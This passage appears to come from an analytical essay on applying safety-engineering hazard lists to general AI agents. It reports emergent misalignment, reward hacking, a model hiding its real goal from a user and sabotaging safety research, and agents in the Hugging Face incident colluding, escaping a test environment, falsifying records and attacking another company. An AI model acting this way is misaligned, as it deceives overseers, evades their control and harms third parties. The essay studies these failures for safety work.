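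This is a strong diagnosis, but "intractable" here means that there are too many applications to assess. Khlaaf does not try to count them, and the recommendation assumes that engineers can assess one use at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar but more cautious point: people use general-purpose AI for many tasks that its developers often did not anticipate, which makes it hard to assure safety across all of them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that report, has a conclusion headed "'Safe General-Purpose AI' is an oxymoron", but it only advises preferring simpler systems in many safety-critical settings.

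The best reply is that computers and electricity also have open-ended uses, and the companies that supply them do not assess each one. A laptop manufacturer checks that the battery will not catch fire. If a hospital uses the laptop to control an infusion pump, whoever builds that system assesses the pump.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. They explain that a system's hazards lie in its environment, so analysing them requires knowing where the system will operate. They conclude that the developers who build applications on a foundation model, a general model that other companies use in their products, must do the hazard analysis. The model's maker could support them with general claims about the model.

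If this is right, the maker of a general model doesn't need a complete list of failure conditions, just as the maker of a computer chip doesn't. But someone else then has to write one. It is reasonable to ask this of a company that builds a triage tool for hospitals. But when a member of the public asks a general agent to organize an elderly parent's medicines, there is no application developer, and the user is unlikely to do a hazard analysis first.

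The comparison with electricity is also limited, because a power company supplies the same thing to every customer at a known voltage, and the direct dangers are mostly shock, fire and loss of supply, while an agent's actions differ with every request. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that a general tool will face more demands than any single application built on it, so it should perhaps meet a higher standard, even though it seems harder to assure.

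### Failures outside a closed world

Risk calculations usually make a closed-world assumption, treating anything missing from their list as impossible. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this assumption fails for frontier AI. In nuclear power and aerospace, they write, engineers can clearly specify and bound the ways a system fails. But advanced AI systems have general capabilities and work in open-ended environments, so new, difficult-to-list failures can emerge.

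They also say that if a model of AI risk contains only some of the scenarios, its total is likely to be a lower bound. A lower bound can still help to compare two safeguards or find the largest known danger. It is much less useful for showing that the risk is below a limit, which a probabilistic safety target requires.

The contrast with older industries is too sharp. Engineers in those industries assume their list of failures is complete because the assumption is useful, but the 787 battery fires and Fukushima showed that it is not quite true. A reactor's calculated risk is also a lower bound if scenarios are missing and the other estimates are right. The claim about AI is more convincing if it is about how much the list leaves out.

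The evidence for even that version is limited. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, but the contrast with nuclear power and aerospace was part of their argument for holding the workshop, and they did not test that contrast. They also focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI. They say little about failures such as an office agent sending a file to the wrong person.

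What people already do wrong is a promising guide to the hazards of that kind of agent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can often foresee the hazards of AI by considering how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in a similar role. They think Microsoft should have used this approach to foresee that users would teach its chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Banks know a lot about how clerks lose or steal money, and an agent with a clerk's access could do much of the same damage.

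But Bloomfield and Rushby make this argument for AI systems with specific functions. They think engineers can predict such a system's hazards from its function and setting, but would have to consider every function and every setting for a general-purpose system. A bank can draw on its experience of bad clerks because it knows the agent will do a clerk's job. Some of an agent's failures also have no close human equivalent, such as repeating the same request 10,000 times without noticing.

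### Harm without a failure

Aviation's failure conditions all start from a failure or an error, but some harm from AI does not. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended, because in safety engineering intended behaviour can itself cause harm.

Suppose a company tells an agent to get as many replies to its emails as possible, and the agent sends spam to thousands of people. Syed and colleagues list a case like this as an alignment failure, but the agent may have followed its instruction exactly. In a similar scenario from Chen and colleagues, a household robot is carrying hot soup when a child runs in front of it. The robot makes an emergency stop, as it should, and the soup spills and scalds the child.

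This is a serious problem for a list that starts with the loss or malfunction of a function, but older systems have it too. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that accidents in complex systems often happen when parts that work correctly interact unexpectedly. Newer methods such as STPA look for these interactions, and the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance also covers functions that work as intended. An engineer who thought to consider soup could find the soup hazard with these methods.

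Harm that comes from the user's purpose is harder to assess. An agent can follow much the same steps to help one person recover a forgotten password and another break into a stranger's account. Knives and telephones can also be used for both harmless and criminal purposes, and their makers do not list every crime people might commit with them.

AI developers, unlike knife makers, can make refusal a function of their product. If an agent is supposed to refuse harmful requests, then helping with one is a malfunction, and engineers can list it as a row in the assessment. OpenAI tested two versions of Operator on requests involving illicit activities. The newer version refused all of them, and the older one refused 97 percent. The newer version also wrongly refused 13 percent of acceptable requests, compared with 30 percent for the older one. Those refusals belong in the row for instructions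 the agent does not carry out.

The refusal row still covers everything from petty fraud to mass poisoning, so it cannot be given a single severity either. Someone must also decide which requests are harmful, and the agent must recognize them. A user can hide a request's purpose or split the work into steps that each look innocent.

### A list that goes out of date

Even a good list of an agent's failures would need frequent revision. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that people keep finding new uses for general-purpose AI, and that each can expose society to new harms. Jackson and colleagues add that most current models of AI risk describe a single point in time. Attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, and experts at the workshop worried that risk modelers lack the resources to keep up.

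A new tool can add hazards beyond its own because an agent can combine it with other tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Operator could already use the web, and ChatGPT agent, released about six months later, added a terminal and access to users' files. An agent with both a browser and file access could copy a private document onto a public website, which it could not do with either alone.

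Aircraft change too, and manufacturers reassess whatever a modification affects. An AI developer could do the same for each new tool or version, but would have less time to do it. Each version would also spend less time in service, leaving less time for omitted failures to appear. Both differences come from the faster pace of releases, so a slower schedule would reduce them.

New uses are harder to manage in this way because they can appear without any change to the product. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety engineers to consider "off-label" uses of any system, meaning uses its makers did not expect. A general agent makes such uses unusually easy because the user only has to describe the task. An airliner's design limits what an airline can do with it, but millions of people can give an agent a new kind of task within days of somebody posting the idea online.

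### Agents that look for a way through

Any general-purpose tool has open-ended uses and can cause harm without failing, and a list of its failures can become outdated. AI makes all three problems worse, and an agent that plans its own work adds two more.

First, neither the maker nor the user of an agent chooses the steps it takes. Someone who pays bills with a spreadsheet decides on each payment and can stop at any point, but someone who tells an agent to pay them may not know which accounts it will open, what it will download or whom it will contact. Aviation engineers divide each function into smaller ones and examine them before the first flight, whereas a planning agent divides up its task while working and may do so differently next time. This weakens the reply that application developers can write the list of failures, because even they do not know all the smaller functions.

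The second is that an agent can search for weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system can "discover and exploit previously unknown failure modes", for example by reaching its objective in a way its designers did not anticipate. Unlike a burst hydraulic line, which does not try another route when a valve blocks it, an agent that cannot open a file might look for a copy, a different program or somebody else's password.

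This upsets the arithmetic of fault trees. Suppose a safeguard fails to block one route in every 1,000, and an agent tries one route at random. The chance that it gets through is 0.1 percent. If the agent keeps trying until it has tested 1,000 independent routes, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. A second safeguard helps less than a fault tree would suggest, because the agent can search for a way past that one too. The probability then depends on how long and how cleverly the agent searches, and neither is a fixed property of the safeguard.

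Wisakanto and colleagues support their claim with argument rather than an experiment, and they go too far in comparing modern AI to a control system whose logic "could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". In many deployed agents, the underlying model stays the same between releases. Its behaviour changes because its instructions, memory and situation change. These changes in behaviour are hard to predict, but they don't mean that the model is rewriting itself. An agent can still search for ways to complete a task without rewriting itself, and the test in which Claude Fable cheated on a task shows that a model can take a shortcut its users did not want.

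The best reply is that an agent's search adds routes to an outcome but not new outcomes. "Money leaves the account without the owner's approval" is one row in the assessment, whether the agent guesses a password or persuades a bank employee. Security engineers have long protected systems against people who search for weaknesses, and they can limit how much money can leave without listing every route. For an agent with access to a single bank account, an engineer could write that row and assign it a severity class based on how much is in the account and who depends on it. But the engineer would have no sound way to calculate its probability, because the known routes may not include the one the agent finds.

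## Which AI failures were foreseen

For each AI failure so far, researchers can check whether anyone described it beforehand. The results give some idea of how much of a hazard list people could have written in advance.

The check has to be strict because old warnings are easy to match to new events. "AI systems will do things nobody intended" fits almost every failure, but no engineer could set a target from it. A row in the braking table, by contrast, gives the function, what goes wrong, the phase of flight and the effect. A fair test therefore checks whether somebody named the failure in writing beforehand, how much detail they gave, and how severe they expected the failure to be.

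Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, writes that people mostly describe catastrophic AI risks vaguely, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to cause a catastrophe.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers including Owain Evans of the nonprofit TruthfulAI gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on examples in which a user who seemed to know little about programming asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humans. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad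 misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

Evans described the control experiments in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the researchers trained the model on similar code without the security holes, the misbehaviour disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to study it in a security class. The misbehaviour therefore seems to come from training the model to slip insecure code to someone who did not ask for it. Even then, the model misbehaved only some of the time.

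The researchers also ran what Evans calls "a little survey", in which they asked people to predict the result without saying that they already had it, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans gave no figures. The researchers also asked what people expected, while a hazard list covers what its writers think is possible. Aviation engineers do not expect an airliner's wheels to lock during takeoff, but they still list it as a hazard. Evans also knows of no earlier theory or argument that predicted emergent misalignment, which is better evidence that a list from 2024 would have left it out.

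Later experiments also found the effect outside artificial setups. Anthropic trained a Claude model much as it normally trains models to code, but included some tasks on which the model could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding. When researchers had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Anthropic also found some unintended misalignment in models it had trained for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones. Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, and even on unpopular tastes in music.

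Researchers can now partly predict where emergent misalignment will appear. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close 822 questions were to the harmful training examples in a model's internal representation, before the model was trained on those examples. After training, the closest questions tended to get the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before the extra training could predict how well it would behave afterwards.

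The effect may also be easier to avoid than it first seemed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. But researchers still don't agree on why it happens. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that two models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways.

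All of these predictions came after the discovery, which Li and colleagues say happened by accident. Aviation also learns about omitted failures when they occur unexpectedly, but this one did little harm because it first appeared in an experiment. Developers writing a hazard list today can include emergent misalignment and test for it.

### Reward hacking and pretended compliance

Reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, is a much better example of a failure that was foreseen. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so switches off its vision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case from about the same time, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing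 the race.

By about a decade ago, people had named reward hacking, explained how it works and seen a harmless example, a boat going in circles on a screen. They could not say how much harm it would do, because that depends on what the system can do. An agent that can break into computers has far more harmful ways to raise its score.

Theorists also described pretended compliance in some detail before anyone saw it in a language model. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that a model might realize it is being trained, behave as its trainers want so that they do not change it, and pursue a different goal later.

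Anthropic's model that learned to cheat did something similar. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that humans would not like this. It then told the user its goal was to be helpful and harmless. This matches only part of the theory, since hiding a goal from a user is not the same as behaving well to avoid being changed. It was also less dangerous than the theory suggested, because the model wrote its plan where researchers could read it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that current models are not very strategic about this but do not always reveal what they are doing either.

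### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on several of its models. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents worked on isolated computers and were not supposed to communicate with one another. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

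Most of the agents had already found the correct answer to their task by cheating. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks compiled from existing lists, shows which parts of this incident people had already named. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks into 24 subdomains. The table uses the March 2025 version, from more than a year before the incident.

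| What the agents did | Matching subdomain | What its description mentions | Source documents that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on a test | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Reward hacking | 48% |
| Tried to falsify records of their own actions | The same | Deception | 48% |
| Broke into another company's computers | AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Cyber-offense | 25% |
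| Worked together without permission | Multi-agent risks | Collusion | 5% |

The repository therefore already contained every main part of the incident, although only about three of its 65 source documents covered multi-agent risks. Someone could also have foreseen the combination. The 24 subdomains make 2,024 possible sets of three, but the three in the table belong to a single group of six, which makes only 20 sets, few enough for an analyst to work through in a few days.

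However, that analyst would probably not have predicted what triggered the agents' behavior or how far they would go. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five mistaken assumptions in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Even after reading OpenAI's first announcement, Cotra expected a few separate escapes and agents that wanted to steal answers. The investigation instead found hundreds of agents working together, some of which risked failing their own task to get information for the others. If an expert who knows about an incident can be this wrong about it, a hazard list written a year earlier is unlikely to get the details right.

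One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wrote that people had predicted the incident only "in the macro". The commenter had expected intelligent, deceptive behaviour in pursuit of arbitrary goals, but not agents that recruited others to help the group.

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. It attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. It is fair to call the combination unexpected, but its parts were not rare. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents had also been leaving one another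 messages since May. Anthropic had already reported agents escaping from a test environment in order to cheat, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI's staff had seen an early form of the failure. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared software service to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day.

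This case resembles Boeing's mistake with MCAS more than the omission of the tsunami at Fukushima. People at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing but did not consider it serious enough to stop the test. Listing "agents communicate outside their test environment" as a failure would not have helped much unless the entry also included a severity class and instructions for staff.

METR's account is limited because its investigators looked mostly at a single week, could not run the main model and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

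### What the lists of AI risks cover

The MIT repository has grown quickly. It started in 2024 with 43 source documents and, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*, over 700 risks. By March 2025 it had 1,612 risks from 65 documents. In December 2025, nine more sources brought the total to over 1,700 risks, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

Slattery and colleagues record each risk as its source presents it, so one hazard can appear many times under different names. The growth in their total therefore does not show that people keep discovering new hazards. Nobody can use that total to estimate how many hazards are still missing, because such estimates require a count of distinct hazards.

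On average, a document mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains, so someone who relied on one typical document would miss two-thirds of them. The broadest document mentions 19. These results are not directly comparable with those from the defence companies that listed hazards for the same equipment, because those companies had the same brief, while the AI documents differ in scope. For example, a document about discrimination has no reason to cover cyberattacks.

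People who compile lists of AI risks do not claim that the lists are complete. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) designed their catalogue for general-purpose AI as a checklist to make engineers less likely to overlook a risk. They warn readers not to treat the catalogue, or anything based on it, as exhaustive.

A more direct test would be to check whether new incidents fit categories that already existed. The AI Incident Database offers plenty of material, with more than 3,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that shows risks and incidents from the same subdomain side by side, which would make the comparison easier.

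As with the hospital's medication errors, the result would depend on how broad the categories are. Nearly every malfunction fits a category as wide as "lack of capability or robustness". After the Hugging Face attack, the consultancy Shostack + Associates wondered in *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* whether its list of AI threats would one day need an entry for "benchmarkmaxxing", roughly the pursuit of a high test score above all else. Reward hacking already covers much of that, so the answer depends on how detailed the list is meant to be.

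A fair comparison would also count the warnings that have not come true. A list with 1,700 entries will match many future events, including some that its authors did not have in mind.

### Which predictions a target needs

People have often predicted the broad category of an AI failure, but rarely its mechanism, timing and severity. Setting a probabilistic safety target requires only the failure condition and its severity, so Boeing could set one for a battery fire without knowing every way a battery might catch fire.

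By that standard, only the cause of emergent misalignment was missing. A developer could have listed failure conditions such as "the assistant gives dangerous advice" and "the assistant deceives the user" long before 2025. This supports lists based on outcomes.

But an unknown cause can still make the resulting calculation badly wrong, especially if it affects several safeguards at once. Suppose one AI model writes code and another reviews it, and each fails on one task in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both models fail on one task in a million. But if a fault they share from training makes both fail on one task in 10,000, the combined failure rate is about a hundred times higher than calculated. Emergent misalignment makes this kind of error more likely, because a single training fault can cause many kinds of misbehaviour that an analyst would otherwise treat as separate.

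A target can also be set without knowing when a hazard will become real, but the engineers who design the safeguards need to know roughly when. OpenAI knew that AI might one day carry out cyberattacks, but it did not know which model would be the first to break out of a test environment. It designed its test environment around its understanding of the threat at the time, and its models then found software weaknesses that nobody had known about.

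Severity is the hardest of these to do without, because it determines the target. The Hugging Face attack is hard to grade even in hindsight. OpenAI reports that the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data. Cotra thinks it was more than halfway from the simple reward hacks of six months earlier to an AI takeover. On aviation's scale, one analyst might call it minor because nobody was hurt, while another might call it catastrophic because of what it could lead to. The allowed probabilities for those two classes differ by a factor of a million.

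## Ways to manage hazards without a complete list

Long before general AI, engineers developed several methods for dealing with failures they could not grade or predict. Many of these methods work alongside probabilistic safety targets. Each still needs a list of some kind, but for an AI system some of these lists are much easier to write than a full list of failure conditions.

### Design rules in place of probabilities

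The FAA exempted single brake failures from its probability targets, relying instead on a limit on how much such a failure may lengthen the stopping distance. The exemption is narrow, so the targets still apply if a broken hydraulic line in the brakes also keeps the ground spoilers from deploying.

The FAA also exempts some emergency equipment, including emergency lighting, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of a given scenario. The agency has not been able to define scenarios that manufacturers could use to show compliance, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An escape slide, for example, must deploy five times in a row without a failure. Five successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 45 percent, so the test checks the design but provides no evidence that failure is very unlikely.

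To write a rule like this, engineers need to know which effect to limit, but not what causes it or how often it happens. Some effects of an AI agent are just as easy to limit. A company can cap how much an agent spends in a day or how many records it deletes, and the cap works whether the agent misread an instruction or followed a malicious web page. Such a rule is harder to write for advice, because wrong answers about medicine have no single quantity that engineers can limit, as they can limit stopping distance for brakes.

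### Single failures and layers of protection

Aircraft manufacturers must assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The only exception is for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to claim this exception. The rule therefore protects passengers even when engineers have badly underestimated how often a part fails.

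An AI developer could apply the same rule by treating the whole model as one part. It would assume that the model takes the worst action its access allows, then add safeguards until that action could not cause a catastrophe. Research on AI control starts from a similar assumption, that a model may be working against the people who run it. The developer would need to list catastrophic outcomes and everything the model can reach, but would not need to know why the model misbehaves. The list of what the model can reach can also be incomplete, as OpenAI found when agents in its cybersecurity test escaped an environment meant to isolate them.

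The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. This standard is demanding for AI because a model and the model that checks it may share a fault from training. By this standard, the developer would have to count the two models as one safeguard until it showed that they fail independently. A spending limit enforced by a bank is easier to defend as a separate safeguard because the bank's software does not depend on the model.

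Nuclear engineers use several layers of protection, an approach they call "defence in depth". Metal tubes hold the fuel, a sealed circuit holds the cooling water, and a containment building surrounds the reactor. Emergency cooling and evacuation plans add further protection. The containment building can hold radioactive material whatever caused the accident. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

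Layers of protection help much less when one cause defeats several of them. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Engineers who rely on layers can leave many causes off their list, but they still have to find the ones that affect more than one layer.

Human review, monitoring and access limits can also weaken together at an AI company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a generic AI company whose programmers use an AI coding agent. The same internal policies govern the programmers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, staff might grant more exceptions to access rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the review process unchanged while the agent writes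 more code. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, but together they would weaken all three safeguards.

Human review may also be less independent than it looks. The agent supplies an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may only confirm that the code does what the agent described. Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from public documents and did not observe them inside a company, so the patterns are plausible ways for layers to fail together, but they aren't evidence of how often this happens.

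### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Engineers can't take a failure rate for software from similar parts, because a software fault causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. They can test a simple system in every state, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex one.

Aviation uses development assurance, planned and systematic work to find and correct mistakes in a system's requirements, design and implementation. The software standard DO-178C has five levels of rigour, normally set by the severity of the failure conditions the software could contribute to.

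| Worst severity class | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 |
| Major | C | 62 |
| Minor | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 |

At level C, for example, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome. Meeting all 71 objectives gives a manufacturer strong evidence of careful work, but not a failure rate for its software.

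The method avoids one number, but its level of rigour still depends on the list of failure conditions. An AI developer could do without the list by using the strictest level for everything, but that would be expensive, and the techniques would still not suit machine learning.

Khlaaf points out that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers could check every line of the code that trains and runs a model and still know little about how it will answer a question. Many of the usual ways to build confidence in software, such as proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, have no equivalent yet for machine-learning models. Khlaaf recommends checking the training data too. Careful checks could catch mislabelled or malicious examples, but researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, so developers may not know which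 examples are dangerous.

### Ranking by severity alone

Medical-device makers often face hazards whose probability of harm they cannot estimate. Under ISO 14971, they list the possible consequences and use these to decide which risks to control. ISO's guidance gives software failure and sabotage as examples of such hazards.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, goes further and requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail. They then put it in one of three classes based on the worst harm a failure could cause: no injury, a non-serious injury, or a serious injury or death. The class determines how much development work and documentation the standard requires. A manufacturer can justify a lower class by adding protection outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that limits how fast an infusion pump can deliver a drug.

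This approach needs a list of hazardous situations and their worst effects, but no probabilities. It therefore cannot distinguish likely disasters from unlikely ones. It gives the same rank to a fault that would kill a patient every year and one that would kill a patient every 10,000 years. For a general AI agent, nearly every hazard would get the top rank.

The infusion pump suggests that developers can make the ranking more useful by limiting an agent's access, which limits the severity of many failures whatever the user's task. An agent that can read a hospital's appointment calendar but not its drug records cannot change a patient's dose. It could still give a nurse bad advice, and limiting its access to computers does not control what the nurse does with that advice.

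### Restricting where a system works

Engineers can also shorten the list of failure conditions by restricting a system to a stated set of operating conditions, called an operational design domain, as makers of self-driving cars do. Khlaaf proposed doing the same for AI.

Khlaaf divides the domain into five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money. Assessors must consider every category, even those that do not look risky. The application category contains 17 areas, including finance, law and human health. These areas are starting points, too broad to grade by themselves, since "human health" could mean booking an appointment or choosing a dose of insulin.

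The proposal still needs probabilities, because Khlaaf rates each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity. Khlaaf acknowledges that nobody can yet quantify new kinds of AI failure the way engineers quantify control system failures. A narrower domain makes the probabilities easier to estimate, because tests and past incidents are more likely to resemble future use.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 addresses harm that occurs without a malfunction. For example, a car's camera may work as designed but fail to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

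| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers confirm that the car handles them | Engineers improve the car or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | No action needed | Engineers search for them and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |

The unknown hazardous area covers dangerous scenarios that are missing from the list. Engineers look for these scenarios in simulations and on real roads, then add the ones they find to the known scenarios. They cannot count what remains, but if a car drives for long enough without a new kind of dangerous event, they can argue that the remaining risk is small. The argument applies only within the domain, because a million kilometres on dry highways provide little evidence about driving in snow.

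UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case and contains long lists of hazards and design problems to consider when writing it. The lists are reminders, and a company must add whatever else applies to its vehicle. The company must also watch for surprises after launch and update the safety case, so the standard treats the list as unfinished throughout the vehicle's life.

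An AI developer could use both standards as models for a customer-service agent that only changes flight bookings. The main difficulty is keeping the agent inside its domain. A car can check its position on a map, but an AI model often has to infer what a user is trying to do. Developers can avoid some of that guesswork by giving the agent only the booking tool, though it could still answer unrelated questions.

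Making an AI system less general is probably the best way to manage hazards in most commercial uses, but it does not show that engineers can list the failures of a general system. To use this method, a company that sells an agent for any task on a computer would have to give up much of what it sells.

### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Aviation is restricting machine learning in several ways at once. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. The committee's draft guideline, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers how to develop aircraft and air-traffic systems that contain machine learning.

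Engineers who use the guideline must still carry out a functional hazard assessment. If the assessment calls for a level of rigour above C, they cannot use the guideline. This limit deals with the weakness of the evidence by keeping machine learning out of roles that need the rigour reserved for hazardous or catastrophic failures. The committee explains the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

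The first edition also covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. It leaves out security and human factors. The committee had aimed to publish the guideline in June 2026, but in late October the European half's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of December 31. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, is due in June 2027.

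A general AI agent falls well outside the guideline's limits, and an airline could not change that with more rigorous testing. Developers commonly train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, the agents have no fixed function to assess, and some of their possible failures are more severe than "major".

The AI systems that do fit are much smaller. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) presents a way to describe the operating conditions of the machine-learning part itself, and tries it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to store its data more compactly. Engineers can describe the inputs to such a system largely as ranges of numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, but no comparable description exists for everything a person might type into a general agent.

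EASA is developing its AI rules in stages. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not responded by September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

In its latest concept paper, which it opened for comment until August 12, EASA (2026) went beyond these systems to add reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all. The paper proposes technical guidance and does not yet permit the use of such systems, but it shows that the present limits may loosen as engineers find ways to assess less restricted AI.

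### Indexing hazards by what a system can do

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the system general and have analysts search for hazards in four categories instead of listing the system's functions. The categories are the system's capabilities, such as writing software; its areas of knowledge, such as virology; its affordances, meaning what its setting allows it to do, such as sending email; and the parts of society it could affect.

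For each entry, analysts look for related hazards and trace, step by step, how each one could harm people or the environment. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card for the whole system.

Listing capabilities suits a general AI system better than a functional hazard assessment does, because a new task often uses capabilities that are already on the list. Someone who invents a new kind of online fraud may still rely on an agent's ability to write persuasive messages and send email. An analyst could therefore find the hazard without predicting the exact crime.

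Combining 20 capabilities, 20 areas of knowledge, 10 affordances and 10 areas of impact would give an analyst 40,000 sets of four, too many to check one by one. Wisakanto and colleagues have analysts sample the hazards instead. They accept that no current method can guarantee safety, and they recommend leaving an ample buffer for risks that nobody foresees.

Broad bands also become less precise when analysts combine them. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and analysts put the chance of each, once the previous one has happened, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The chance of all five is then between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100,000. An estimate this broad can still support a decision if the whole range lies on one side of the limit. Here, it would show that the system meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but not whether it meets a limit of 1 in a billion.

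Tests can narrow some of the bands. For example, a developer can measure how often a model breaks into a practice network. The result shows what the model can do when asked, but the analysts also need to know how often it would try in real use.

### Starting from losses

The standard guide to STPA, the method that starts from unacceptable losses, is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), and Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps:

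1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to an aircraft. They then identify hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss under the worst conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it should not, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
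4. They work out why that might happen.

On an aircraft, one command is "apply the brakes". If the wheels skid across a wet runway without turning, a computer might register the aircraft as still in the air and keep the brakes off. No part has failed, since the sensor correctly reports that the wheels are not turning. An analyst using STPA is led to this case by asking why the command might come too late. An analyst who looked only for broken parts could easily miss it.

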